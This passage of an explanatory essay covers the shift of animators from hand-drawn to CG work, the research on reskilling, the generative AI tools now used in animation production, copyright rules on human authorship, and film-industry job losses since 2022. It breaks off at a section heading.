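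How long the recovery took depends on the measure. According to The Animation Guild's *Who's Working in What Classifications* (2010), membership was close to 3,000 again by May 2010, about nine years after Disney's first big round of cuts and 16 years after the 1994 figure. Employment reached a record in 2013, or 12 years after those cuts. Hulett attributed the growth to profitable films and series leading producers to make more of them, which had also driven the boom of the 1990s.

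Most of the new jobs were in different kinds of work from the old ones. Hulett estimated that hand-drawn work made up 90 per cent of the total in 1994 and 1995, and 30 to 35 per cent in 2009. With 3,000 members in the mid-1990s and 2,565 people at work in October 2009, those shares imply that hand-drawn jobs fell from about 2,700 to between 770 and 900. This was a drop of roughly two-thirds, while total employment fell by about 15 per cent. The 2009 share includes storyboard artists and designers who drew on a screen. Without them, Hulett estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent.

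The jobs were also less secure. In the 1990s, studios had signed artists to long contracts. By 2009, the Animation Guild wrote, only DreamWorks still did this, and other studios hired people for one production and let them go when it ended. Pay also didn't rise with employment as it had in the 1990s. The Guild described wages as "remarkably stagnant" at the end of 2014, although about 3,400 people were working under its contracts, and suggested that employers might be colluding.

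Two layoffs in the record year of 2013 show how much an animator's prospects depended on the type of animation. DreamWorks, which made CG films, laid off more than 300 people in the first quarter. Disney hired many of them within months because it was rushing to finish *Frozen*, though it laid off staff again that autumn. *From Snow White to Wreck-it Ralph* (Weinberg, 2013) reports that Disney also dismissed nine hand-drawn animators in April, a month after saying it had no further plans for hand-drawn films. Cartoon Brew listed Nik Ranieri and Ruben Aquino among them. They were some of the studio's best-known artists, but few if any studios nearby were hiring for a hand-drawn feature. Mark Henn, the former trainee, was one of the few who stayed.

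## Reskilling and the careers of displaced animators

Most of Disney's hand-drawn artists had to find other work or change how they worked about ten years before Ranieri and Aquino did. Studios and the union offered hundreds of people retraining in computer animation (CG), and many animators learned it well. But CG films had fewer jobs, so some of the retrained artists still could not find CG work.

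### What carried over from drawing

In the shot of the girl and the cat, a hand-drawn animator knows that the girl should bend her knees before she lifts, that the cat's tail should keep swinging after its body stops, and that the audience needs to see the girl's face. These principles of timing, acting and staging work much the same way with a digital model. Frank Gladstone, head of artistic development at DreamWorks, said in Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels* that such fundamentals "always cross over".

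Draughtsmanship lost much of its value in CG because the modeller has already set a character's appearance before the animator begins. On a drawn film, the animator has to keep the character recognisable in every pose. Canemaker writes that artists at Disney had made or lost their careers on their drawing skill.

Some people who drew well found the change harder. Kevin Koch, the union's president, told Animation Magazine in 2003 that artists who "kind of draw their way through animation problems" would struggle until they no longer had to think about the computer. His own move had been fairly smooth because he had always approached animation technically and logically. Gladstone, however, had seen some clean-up artists who had drawn too carefully to become animators on paper find jobs as CG animators. They may have ended up better placed than before, even though clean-up work was disappearing.

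CG also required skills that drawing had not. A drawing only has to look right from the camera's position, but a model's pose can look fine from the front and wrong from the side. Animators also had to check, for example, that a girl's arm did not pass through a cat. Kathleen O'Reilly, who managed training at the effects studio Rhythm & Hues, worked with one very talented animator who was using a keyboard for the first time. File directories made little sense to him until he explained how he used to organise his drawings, which gave them something to compare the directories with.

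Gladstone thought that background painters moved well into lighting because they had always decided where the light fell. He thought moving into effects was much harder because CG effects involved a lot of programming. Peter De Mund, who had drawn effects by hand, avoided this difficulty on *Chicken Little* (2005), Disney's first all-CG feature made without Pixar. He sculpted splashes frame by frame, much as he had once drawn droplets. Steve Goldberg, the film's effects supervisor, said in Computer Graphics World's *The Sky's the Limit* (2005) that the idea sounded crazy until the team saw that De Mund worked faster than most people could run and adjust a simulation.

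Some animators also kept drawing to plan their work. Jason Ryan, a supervising animator on *Chicken Little*, sketched a performance on a tablet, got the director's approval, and then posed the model to match. Disney gave tablets to all the film's former hand-drawn animators. Ryan said he went from three or four feet of film a week (two or three seconds) on *Dinosaur* to more than 16 feet (nearly eleven seconds) on *Chicken Little*. Sketching can't account for the whole increase, because by then he had several more years of CG experience and the studio had built better tools.

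Disney was slow to recognise that it still needed some of its artists' drawing skills. In 2001 it planned to cut more than half its layout artists. Four years later Chris Sanders, who was directing the CG film *American Dog*, told Desowitz that the studio had "temporarily lost touch" with layout artists it desperately needed (*'Chicken Little' & Beyond*). He brought some of them back because they could explore a location on paper in days, and building rough digital sets was a poor way to explore one.

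### Who got retrained and who paid

According to *Making The Leap*, a conference presentation abstract, Disney did most of its cross-training in 2002 and 2003, and most of the artists had very little computer experience. The artists were divided over the change, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Taipei Times (2005). In April 2003 Glen Keane, a 31-year veteran who had created Ariel and the Beast, invited about 50 animators to discuss the merits of hand-drawn and computer animation. He had opposed the change until he tried to make a computer-animated ballerina. Keane hesitated, then answered "I'm in" when a CG supervisor asked whether he would give up his pencil to get the results he was describing.

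Three weeks later David Stainton, the division's president, told more than 525 employees that Disney would stop making hand-drawn films for the foreseeable future. Anyone interested in CG could sign up for a six-month "boot camp". *Computer Graphics World* says the training for *Chicken Little* lasted 18 months, which may include time spent learning on the production.

About half the *Chicken Little* crew came from hand-drawn animation. Stainton presented this as a commitment to Disney's artists, but it is a poor guide to an individual animator's chances, because Disney was choosing from a much larger group. In *Suspended Animation*, Koenig (2003) describes one round of selection in which thirteen retrained animators competed for six places by submitting scenes they had made on computers. Some had finished the boot camp six months before others, so they had more time to polish their work.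 The seven who missed out included John Pomeroy, the supervising animator for John Smith in *Pocahontas*.

Koenig was hostile to Disney's policy and relied on unnamed insiders. Most of the seven were still under contract, so he was only predicting that they would lose their jobs. But his account is plausible. One insider told him that all 13 had done well, and that Disney had already given places to animators from its former effects unit, the Secret Lab.

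At DreamWorks, an experienced CG artist might need a week or two to learn the studio's own tools, while a hand-drawn animator who had never used a computer could need more than ten weeks. Animation World Network reports that even then, it often took a year or more of work before the tools felt natural. Steve Hulett, the union's business representative, said DreamWorks had retrained more of its hand-drawn crew than any other studio.

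The Animation Guild, the union local, used a federal grant to train 800 members in the image editor Photoshop, the CG program Maya and the compositing program Shake. This was a large effort for a local with between 2,000 and 3,000 members, but learning Photoshop did not necessarily prepare someone to animate in CG. Hulett said the union had offered classes to hundreds of hand-drawn artists whom studios later laid off, but did not say how many found CG work.

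Lessons probably cost less than supporting animators while they retrained. Hand-drawn animators earned a median of $1,963 a week in 2003, or about $51,000 over six months. At that rate, the $1 million that Disney had set aside for retraining in 2002 would have covered six months' wages for only about 20 animators, with nothing left for teaching. Studio employees were paid while they took studio courses, but laid-off artists in union classes had to live on savings, unemployment benefits or other work.

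Laid-off artists also had to show that they already had a decent grasp of CG before studios would hire them. Koch said in 2003 that people with "production-ready skills" might get two job offers at once, but that there was "less of a 'we'll hire and train you' attitude". Artists could get production experience most easily by working on a production, so a place on a studio's programme was worth much more than the lessons alone.

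### Where the animators went

Keane and Ryan are the best-known animators here who moved successfully to CG, but neither was typical. By 2005 Keane was developing a CG version of Rapunzel as its director, and few animators had the standing to get a film designed around what they hoped to do with the computer. Ryan had started earlier, working in CG on *Dinosaur* while Disney was still making several drawn films. By the time his colleagues had to learn CG, he was helping to teach them. Koch also moved to CG and was working on *Shrek 2* for DreamWorks in 2003.

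Storyboarding was a way for displaced animators to keep drawing. Gladstone said some effects animators at DreamWorks had moved to the story department, but he warned that a great animator would not necessarily make a good story artist. He thought the move could be as hard as learning the computer. Many storyboard jobs were in television, but established storyboard artists held most of them, so we can't infer from the number of jobs how many displaced animators took them.

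Aaron Blaise chose independent work. He had co-directed *Brother Bear* (2003) and was developing a CG film at Disney, painting his ideas for it in watercolour. The Executive Brief's *Aaron Blaise left Disney after 3D won*, a second-hand summary of an interview, reports that executives could not see how his vision would work in CG. He began CG training but never finished it, left Disney, and later made a short film, *Snow Bear*, on paper. Blaise kept his skill, but one independent film is weak evidence that other animators could have earned a living the same way.

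For some people, the obstacle was where the jobs were. In xiondebra's *Disney shuts down production on*, a forum thread about Disney halting production at its Florida studio before the studio closed, one of the studio's artists wrote that they could probably return to Burbank, but that their family wanted to avoid Los Angeles. Retraining would not have solved this problem, since the artist already worked in CG and was looking for a job using Houdini, an effects program.

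Closures also broke up teams whose members knew each other's strengths. Tom Bancroft, who spent more than a decade at the Florida studio, told Kinchlow (2026), in *Former Disney Animator*, that its team "knew who was good at what". Even an animator who got a good job elsewhere had to build that knowledge again with new colleagues.

Gladstone said that some artists "had to change careers", but he named none of them. Such artists are often missing from the evidence. Journalists wrote about Ryan and De Mund because they had a film coming out, and most memoirs about animation are by people who stayed in it. Disney, which was retraining many artists at the time, declined to take part in Animation World Network's article. The named careers show which moves were possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often people succeeded.

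### Age, seniority and the risk of switching

Research on live-action directors can help separate the effects of age and experience, because directors could often choose between film and digital cameras for each project. In *Technology Adoption and Career Concerns* (2024, revised April 2026), Goehring, Mezzanotti and Ravid identified the type of camera used for each film and matched it to the director's career. Their main sample covers 1997 to 2009 and excludes animated films, for which going digital meant something different.

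New directors switched to shooting digitally sooner than established ones. From 1997 to 2006, about 10 per cent of first-time directors shot digitally, roughly twice the share among directors with one or two earlier films and three times the share among those with more. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for genre and rating. It also appeared, though less precisely measured, among directors who were at least 40 in 2000, so career stage seems to have mattered separately from age. Directors who had previously done technical jobs were also more likely to switch.

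Goehring and colleagues think newcomers switched because they had more reason to take risks. Suppose a safe method has a 50 per cent chance of earning $60 million and a risky one has a 30 per cent chance of earning $100 million, and both otherwise earn nothing. Both average $30 million. A director who needs $20 million to get another film should choose the safe method, which is more likely to succeed, but one who needs $80 million should choose the risky method, because the safe one can never earn enough. About 70 per cent of the directors in the sample made only one film, so many newcomers needed more than the safe method could earn.

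First-time directors who used digital cameras were less likely to make a second film, but more likely to have a film in the top tenth for financial returns. This may partly reflect the kind of person who chose digital, since directors were not randomly assigned to it.

Experienced directors caught up with newcomers in using digital cameras once the risk fell. After 2006, as cinemas installed digital projectors with help from the studios, the gap between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant. Established animators had a similar reason to wait, because their reputations were worth most on drawn films. But a director who waited could use a digital camera on the next film, whereas a Disney animator who waited until 2003 had to compete for a limited number of places.

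Other research suggests that a change of tools can be especially hard on older workers and highly paid ones. Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, studied American workers from 1984 to 2017. Older workers started using computers later than younger ones in the same occupation but eventually caught up. In the meantime, their wages suffered and more of them stopped working. Kogan and Papanikolaou found that new technology also slowed earnings growth among the highest-paid workers, probably because some of their skills became obsolete. Disney's star animators fit this description well, although Keane's example shows that high standing could also give a person time and choice.

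### Leaving before the work runs out

Timing is easier to study among freelancers, who can change skills from one job to the next. Flash was a popular set of Adobe tools for making web games, advertisements and applications until Steve Jobs announced in April 2010 that Apple's phones and tablets would not support it. In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) followed about 1,400 Flash freelancers on a large online job market and compared them with similar freelancers who had other technical skills.

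Flash job postings fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2015, yet hourly pay did not fall. Many workers began moving to other skills while Flash jobs were still fairly plentiful, and newcomers avoided Flash, so the number of applicants per job stayed about the same. Horton and Tambe attribute this to workers' expectations about what they would learn on the job. Flash jobs had once been attractive partly because they gave workers experience that would be useful later. When workers no longer expected that experience to be useful, the same hourly rate became less attractive.

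Although pay held steady, freelancers with any Flash experience worked about 10 per cent fewer hours than the comparison group. For those who had worked only in Flash, the estimated gap was about 20 per cent. Both figures are imprecise and vary with the method. The most specialised workers also had to send more applications, and they still seemed to be worse off years later.

Flash freelancers who already knew HTML5, one of the technologies that replaced Flash, worked more hours after the announcement, but those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products worked fewer. For an animator around 2000, some experience in CG would have been the equivalent of knowing HTML5, while skill in clean-up or in-betweening would have been more like knowing a second Adobe product.

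The third of workers who had been out of education longest lost both pay and hours, while the youngest third did not. Horton and Tambe (2025) point out that a skill's future decline matters less to older workers because they have fewer working years left. Some may have sensibly decided that a new skill was not worth the trouble, so the losses don't prove that older people were worse at learning.

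Horton and Tambe also surveyed 186 former Flash developers. They had learned new skills mainly by taking paid projects that used them, and they considered such projects much more important than books or classes. Some were willing to accept lower rates to get this work.

Hand-drawn animators had less chance than programmers to switch to new skills. Their pay fell sharply after 2001, which suggests that the supply of animators did not shrink fast enough to protect it. A programmer could try out an unfamiliar language on a small job, but CG features came from a few studios that hired people for months or years and wanted proof of ability first. The closest equivalent to a small trial job was a studio that paid its own animators to learn CG.

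### Moving into work that is also declining

Reskilling is riskier when the same technology affects both the old work and the new. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied 1.6 million jobs on a freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023, including the nine months after ChatGPT's release. They grouped the jobs by skill and compared those closest to language models' abilities with the rest.

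In the more exposed groups, job postings fell by about 22 per cent relative to the others. Bids from freelancers fell by about 17 per cent, so competition for each job rose. Many freelancers responded by bidding for programming work, which paid $345 per job on average against $239 for other work. ChatGPT could help them write code they could not have written before, but it could also help clients write code without hiring anyone. Demand for exposed programming work fell about as much as demand for other exposed work. Because so many freelancers bid for programming jobs, competition rose more there than elsewhere.

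Moving still seems to have been better than staying. Among freelancers who had earned all their income in exposed fields, those who stayed lost about 21 per cent of their monthly income relative to freelancers in less exposed fields. Those who moved had no significant loss, and their earnings per bid rose by about 12 per cent.

It is uncertain how much of this difference came from the move. Freelancers with a perfect rating shifted toward programming about five times as much as the others, and people who had earned nothing before ChatGPT did not shift toward it at all. The movers may have been people who would have coped better anyway. Three-quarters of the freelancers had no reviews, so the comparison by rating is largely between people with an established record on the platform and people without one. Liu and colleagues measured which jobs people bid for, not whether they learned to do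 them well.

An established record may become less useful. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied hiring on the freelance site Upwork after generative AI arrived. According to UX Tigers' summary of their analysis of 2.26 million contracts, clients now give less weight to credentials and reputation. Freelancers may therefore find it harder than in 2023 to enter a new field on the strength of their old reviews.

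The animators of 2003 were luckier in one respect, because demand for CG was growing while demand for drawing shrank. But their studios did not add CG jobs fast enough to absorb them.

### Employer support

The research on directors and freelancers can't show how much employer support matters, because most of them had no employer to retrain them. The evidence from animation is only descriptive, but it suggests that employer support was the most important factor for those who had not started early. A studio programme gave animators wages while they learned, tools adapted to the way they drew, and a film to practise on, whereas union classes could provide only the lessons.

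Support worked only if the studio had a job for the animator afterwards. Age, talent and early training may have influenced which six of Koenig's 13 animators got places on *Chicken Little*, but with only six places, seven would have missed out even if all 13 had been equally good. If retraining were judged only by how many people finished the course, all 13 would have been recorded as successes.

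## Which animation tasks generative tools can do

CG films still needed people to build, pose and light each character. A generative video tool can skip these steps. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction feature in which generative AI made every image, opened in a Los Angeles cinema in December 2026, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026).

Established studios have used the tools more narrowly, for special effects and for work before or after the main production (Cheng, 2026, *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*). One reason is that it is still difficult to reproduce a character exactly, or to change one detail of a shot without changing the rest.

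### How a video model produces a shot

Developers train a video model on a huge number of clips with written descriptions. They add random speckle, called noise, to each clip and train the model to estimate the original clip. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new clip.

For the shot of the girl and the cat, a user might type "a girl in a red coat picks up a grey cat" and add a drawing of the girl. The program fills a block of data representing the whole three seconds with random numbers, called noise. The model removes a little of the noise in a way that fits the words and the drawing, then repeats this many times. Vague patches of red and grey appear first, then figures, then details such as hair and whiskers. Because the model works on all the frames together, the cat usually looks like the same cat throughout the shot.

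A CG studio has a file that records the girl's shape, the exact red of her coat and the controls for her joints, but the video model has no such file. If the next shot shows her from behind, the model has to fill in the back of her coat, which the user's drawing doesn't show. It may add a belt in that shot and a hood in the one after. Users can reduce these inconsistencies by supplying drawings from several angles or by starting a new shot from a frame they have already approved.

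Revisions are difficult for the same reason. Suppose the director likes the shot but wants the cat's tail lower. A CG animator can move the tail's controls and render the shot again without changing anything else. A new prompt to a video model may lower the tail but also alter the girl's expression. Some tools let the user regenerate only a marked part of the picture, but the tail passes in front of the coat, so the tool also has to generate a piece of coat that matches the rest.

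This is a bigger problem for a large studio than for someone working alone. Narayan, Nairn and colleagues explain in *The Limits of Disruption*, an Auckland University of Technology study of visual effects work, that effects studios depend on *determinism*, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Many artists may revise one shot over several months, and each needs to know that the others' work won't change. With some video models, a user can repeat a result by reusing the starting noise, but only if the settings and the model also stay the same.

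### Have the 2026 models solved these problems?

The most concrete evidence of improvement comes from Nik Kleverov, who is directing *Critterz*, an animated feature backed by OpenAI. In a 2026 Fast Company interview, *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film*, he said some shots once took him 1,000 attempts, and even then he had to finish the best one with conventional visual effects. He now needs about five or ten, depending on whether the crew has already made a strong key frame, a still picture that settles how the shot should look.

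Fewer attempts also mean less work for people, because someone has to review the results. An 80-minute film with an average shot of four seconds has 1,200 shots. Ten attempts at each shot would produce about 13 hours of footage, while 1,000 attempts would produce more than 1,300.

The real improvement is probably smaller than those numbers indicate, because Kleverov compared his worst past shots with ordinary current ones, and he has a film to sell. He also said that a director has to be "malleable enough" to make use of happy accidents. A director who accepts such accidents needs fewer attempts than one who must have the tail exactly two inches lower. His figures are therefore better evidence that the models produce usable shots than that they allow precise revisions.

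*Gods Don't Give Gifts* shows that 2026 tools can keep images consistent enough for a feature film, but it was a relatively easy case. It consists of separate vignettes with a linking story, so most of its characters don't have to look the same for an hour and a half.

### Concept art and storyboards

Generative tools are most useful before the film's look is settled, when inconsistent images do little harm. Photoshop made painting faster, but an artist still had to compose the picture. An image generator can produce dozens of complete designs for the girl's village in the time a concept artist takes to sketch one.

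For *AnimAgents*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed six creative directors at three studios and six independent animators. The interviewees often used AI, but it produced far more material than they wanted, and they had to sort through it by hand. They also lost track of earlier decisions, and using separate tools for each stage made it harder to keep the story and the look consistent. Some of the time they saved on making pictures therefore went into choosing and organising them.

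Software can also turn a script into storyboard panels. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial tools that generate finished storyboards give professionals little control, which makes the results hard to refine. A storyboard artist decides, for example, whether the audience sees a girl's face before she reaches for a cat, and whether the cat should be on her left so that the next shot makes sense. A generator can draw any of these versions, but the choice depends on what the director wants the audience to feel.

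Organising the tools better may help. Wang and colleagues built a system in which one AI program coordinates others that specialise in ideas, scripts, design and art. Sixteen professionals rated it well above a single AI assistant for consistency and for managing information. When four professionals used it for a week on their own projects, it made commercial studio work more efficient but was less useful for original work. The developers tested their own system, and the ratings measure users' experience, not the quality of a finished film.

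### In-betweening, clean-up and colour

Older in-betweening programs moved each line of one drawing towards the matching line in the next. This works for an arm that swings sideways but not for a head that turns, because the second ear appears only partway through and has no matching line in the first drawing. Ed Catmull explained in his 1978 review that drawings leave out information the computer needs, because each one is a flat view of a character the animator imagines in three dimensions.

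Generative tools such as ToonCrafter get around this by generating the missing parts. Given a drawing of the girl facing left and one of her facing the viewer, the tool can produce plausible drawings of the turn, including the ear. The animator still has to draw the main poses and decide the timing. If the girl is lifting a heavy cat, she should start slowly, because evenly spaced in-betweens would make the cat look weightless. Someone also has to check the drawings for errors such as an extra finger or a drifting coat button.

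Earlier clean-up software could smooth or thicken a line. A generative tool can redraw a rough sketch as a finished drawing, choosing one line where the animator sketched three. Disney's good inkers had this skill, which the Xerox camera lacked. But the tool may choose a neat line that is wrong for the character, such as one that makes a girl's chin a little too sharp, so that she looks like her older sister. Someone who knows the character has to catch these errors.

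Digital ink and paint still needed a painter for every drawing, and colour could leak through a gap in the outline. Newer programs can take one coloured drawing as a reference and apply its colours to the rest of the shot. People still choose the palette and correct mistakes, such as when the program paints a bit of red sleeve between the cat's legs grey. Correcting 36 drawings should be much quicker than colouring them if the mistakes are few and easy to see.

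### CG animation, lighting and compositing

Some generative tools create movement for an existing CG character. MotionMaker, which Autodesk added to its CG program Maya in 2025, can produce a walk or a run from a path and a few poses. The result is ordinary animation data, so an animator can still lower one foot or delay a turn of the head. This avoids the revision problem of video models, but a walk is one of a character's more standard movements, and the animator still has to make the girl look pleased and slightly afraid of being scratched.

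The largest claimed saving is from Animaj, the studio behind the children's series *Pocoyo*, which says its AI models can cut production time by 85 per cent, with human animators refining the final look. Cartoon Brew reported the claim in its summary of a 2025 report by the research firm Luminate. The figure is the company's own, and *Pocoyo* has simple characters and mostly plain backgrounds. Some of the time saved may also come from computers working faster rather than from people doing less work.

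In lighting, much of the useful AI is older than the generative boom. A computer can render a frame faster by following fewer rays of light, but this makes the picture grainy, so software called a denoiser removes the grain. Narayan and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which denoisers built by major studios greatly reduced rendering times and let artists try more versions. An artist using a denoiser still places the lamps. A video model generates the light along with everything else, so a user who wants a lamp moved has to ask for another version or adjust the finished picture.

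Compositors have also used machine learning for years to cut out figures and remove unwanted objects. Generated shots can make their job harder. In a CG shot of a girl and a cat, the compositor normally gets separate information about each character and its distance from the camera, so darkening only the cat is easy. A generated clip usually arrives as one flat picture, so the compositor has to cut the cat out first. Narayan and colleagues add that some AI tools reduce the range of colour and brightness in an image, which makes those tools hard to use beyond early experiments.

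Narayan and colleagues interviewed effects workers and analyzed news articles from January to June 2025. They found that people valued AI mainly for early ideas, quick prototypes and help with decisions. Legal risk and the need for repeatable results, high image quality and continuity still limited its use in final images. They conclude that the tools move work around instead of replacing artists.

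The study's evidence on final images is somewhat dated because video models have improved a great deal since. Effects artists also have to match real actors and places, while a cartoon only has to be internally consistent. The finding that studios need exact revisions will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how large groups work together, not on the quality of any one model.

### Which roles look most exposed

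The Luminate report, Audrey Schomer's *Animation + AI: 2025 Special Report*, used a 2024 survey by the polling company HarrisX. In the survey, 55 per cent of entertainment workers expected AI to have a "major impact" on animators within two years, compared with 50 per cent for visual effects artists and 16 per cent for makeup artists. Cartoon Brew writes that respondents saw jobs central to animation, including storyboard artist and concept designer, as the most at risk.

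These are respondents' expectations, not measurements of what the tools can do, and many respondents presumably knew little about animation. The job title "animator" also covers very different tasks. Generating an in-between is much easier than deciding how a frightened girl holds a cat, so the risk to an animator depends on how much of the job is drawing in-betweens.

Luminate lists colouring and in-betweening among the repetitive steps that AI may automate, and warns that losing entry-level work could weaken the training of future animators. Gaskell (2025) found similar worries in interviews with seven people working in British animation for an undergraduate dissertation, *You Need to Embrace It*. They mostly saw AI as a tool that still needs a person to get good results, but considered junior roles the easiest to automate and important to the industry's stability. Seven interviews are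 too few to show how common these views are, but the concern is plausible because the tasks that tools do best with light supervision are close to the ones Disney once gave to beginners like Floyd Norman and Mark Henn.

Concept artists also face the threat of imitation. Nearly half of the generative AI users in Luminate's data said they had used the tools to mimic a particular creator or studio, so a client who wants an artist's style may no longer hire the artist. Luminate also describes new jobs, such as "prompt animator", but a new job title is little evidence of how many people will hold it.

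### *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and *Critterz*

Zack London, the director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, says in Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year to make it. Human actors performed all the voices. London compared the tools to a new kind of CGI that made possible things that would otherwise have been "prohibitively expensive". If he is right, nobody lost a job on this film, because it would not have been made without AI.

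*Critterz* began as a five-minute short, released in 2023. AI generated still images of the characters and their forest, and the crew animated them with conventional software. For the feature, announced in September 2025, they planned to use Sora, OpenAI's video model, to generate the moving pictures as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI backs Critterz to show generative AI can deliver* reported a crew of about 30, a budget of under $30 million and a schedule of about nine months. The producers hoped to show the film at Cannes in May 2026.

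OpenAI shut down Sora in March. According to The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model*, it had been using about $1 million of computing a day and had lost more than half of its users from a peak of about a million. Programmers could still use the model until September, but Kleverov's team did not want to rely on a tool that would soon lose support, so it began rebuilding the film with other models and showed only parts of it to buyers at the Cannes market. Bloomberg Law's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported in May that the producers were looking for a distributor and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027.

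A conventional film would also have been late if its main software had disappeared, so the delay does not prove that the original schedule was impossible. But a studio that buys ordinary animation software can often finish a film on an old version, while a crew that depends on a model running on another company's computers may not be able to.

A third film, *Dreams of Violets*, shows how low reported costs can go. *Fountain 0's "Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from the company behind the film, says it took two months and less than $2,000 to make. The film imitates live action, so it is not a direct comparison for animation. The sum can hardly include normal wages for the two directors, let alone anyone else.

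### Katzenberg's forecast

In November 2023, Jeffrey Katzenberg, who had run animation at Disney and then DreamWorks, made a forecast that these films can help test. He said a "world-class animated movie" had once taken 500 artists five years, and that within three years it would take less than 10 per cent of that, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*. The three years ended in November 2026.

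The table gives his numbers in person-years, the work one person does in a year, on the assumption that everyone on each crew worked for the whole period.

| | Crew | Time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenberg's older film | 500 | 5 years | 2,500 |
| His forecast | not given | not given | under 250 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | about 31 | 1 year | about 31, or 47 at 40 hours a week |
| *Critterz*, as planned | about 30 | 9 months | about 23 |

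Both films take less than 2 per cent of the labour that went into Katzenberg's older film, which is far below his limit. *Critterz* will stay under 2 per cent even if the same crew takes twice as long as planned.

But neither film is a fair test of his prediction yet. *Critterz* is unfinished, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a single Los Angeles engagement a few weeks after the deadline, with a wide release due in January 2027. Nobody knows whether a large audience will consider either film equal to a big studio feature. Small crews could also make good features without generative AI. The Latvian film *Flow* (2024), made in the free CG program Blender for about €3.5 million, won the Oscar for best animated feature. So some of the difference between 31 people and 500 comes from making a smaller kind of film.

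The saving looks smaller when measured in money. Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) presented the forecast as one about costs. AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025) gives $100 million to $200 million as the typical cost of a major animated film. If *Critterz* costs close to $30 million, that is 15 to 30 per cent of the typical cost, whereas the forecast was under 10 per cent.

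A $30 million budget is also about $1.3 million for each planned person-year. Wages can't explain most of that, so either the film has large other costs or the crew of 30 leaves out many of the people involved. The budget may even understate what other producers would pay, because OpenAI was providing the models, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Making Its Film Debut with $30M Animation 'Critterz'*.

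Katzenberg was right that a feature could soon need less than a tenth of the labour he remembered, but his claim about world-class films was still unproven when the three years ended.

### Copyright and human authorship

American copyright law protects only work with a human author. In January 2025 the Copyright Office said that, with the tools then available, writing prompts alone did not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. In March a federal appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its sole author. The Office will still protect the human parts of a work that also contains AI-generated material. In 2023 it protected the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the individual images, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

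A studio that generated the girl and the cat from a prompt could therefore own its film's script, voice recordings and editing, but might not be able to stop others from selling a toy of the cat. This would be a serious problem for a company like Disney, which sells toys and runs theme parks.

Having a person design the character reduces the risk. On *Critterz*, human artists make the initial drawings that go into the AI tools, and actors provide the voices. The Copyright Office accepts that a person's own drawing stays protected where it remains recognisable in the generated image. Someone who substantially redraws or edits a generated picture can also claim copyright in those changes.

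The rule probably protects character designers more than in-betweeners. A studio that wants to own the cat needs a person to create it, but using software to draw the frames between two poses drawn by an animator would hardly weaken its claim.

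## How much of the job loss since 2022 is due to AI

American film and video production has lost more than a third of its jobs since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI probably caused only a small part of the loss up to 2025. Studios were making fewer films and series and sending more of the work elsewhere, and they had barely begun to use AI tools when many of the jobs disappeared. AI's part in the 2026 cuts is harder to judge, because the tools were much better by then and the job figures don't separate losses caused by AI from those caused by debt or falling demand.

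### The size of the decline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly employment in film and video production, counting live action and animation together. Employment fell from 289,100 in October 2022 to a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026, a net loss of 103,900 jobs, or 36 per cent, nearly all of it in two periods.

| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
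| October 2022 to January 2023 | 289,100 | 233,400 | −55,700 |
| January 2023 to February 2024 | 233,400 | 232,800 | −600 |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | 232,800 | 185,200 | −47,600 |

Writers and actors went on strike during the middle period, in 2023, and employment fell to 204,100 that October before partly recovering. The first drop is so steep that some of it may be due to how the Bureau compiles its estimates. The peak was also unusually high. In February 2020, before the pandemic, the industry had 244,800 jobs, so about 44,000 of the jobs lost since 2022 had existed only during the boom.

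More recent federal figures cover a wider category that includes cinemas and music. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* puts employment in this category at 328,400 in October 2026, little changed since July. The unemployment rate rose from 7.9 to 19.3 per cent over the same months. That rate comes from a household survey, which probably reaches few film workers in any one month, so the rise may be mostly sampling noise.

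Los Angeles County lost a similar share of its film and television jobs. It averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in the industry in 2025, down 36.3 per cent from the 2022 peak and 21.3 per cent from 2019, according to a county analysis cited in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). These percentages imply about 145,000 jobs at the peak and 117,000 in 2019, so roughly half of the fall reversed the growth of the boom years after 2019.

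In 2024 the Animation Guild estimated from internal surveys that studios had laid off at least a third of its members within a year. TheWrap's *Animation Anger* gives the membership as more than 6,000, so at least 2,000 people would have been laid off. The estimate includes people who had since found other work, and members who had lost a job may have been more likely to answer the surveys. It is still a more useful measure of job loss than the membership total, which can stay steady even when many members are laid off.

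The most recent usable counts of animation jobs alone end in 2024. The federal survey of animators and effects artists runs to May 2025, but its estimates vary too much to show a trend. CVL Economics, a consulting firm, compiled the 2024 figures for the Guild and other groups that wanted a tax credit for animation. TheWrap's *California’s Tax Credits May Soon Offer a Lifeline to Halt Animation’s Exodus* reports that between 2019 and 2024, animation jobs fell by 5 per cent in California but rose by 18 per cent in New York and 72 per cent in British Columbia.

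A 5 per cent fall can be consistent with layoffs for a third of the Guild, because many of those members will have found new jobs and CVL's comparison starts before the boom. In American film and video production, average employment in 2024 was 11 per cent lower than in 2019, but 23 per cent lower than in 2022. Animation employment in California may also have risen until 2022, in which case a comparison with an earlier year hides much of the later fall.

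### When each cause began

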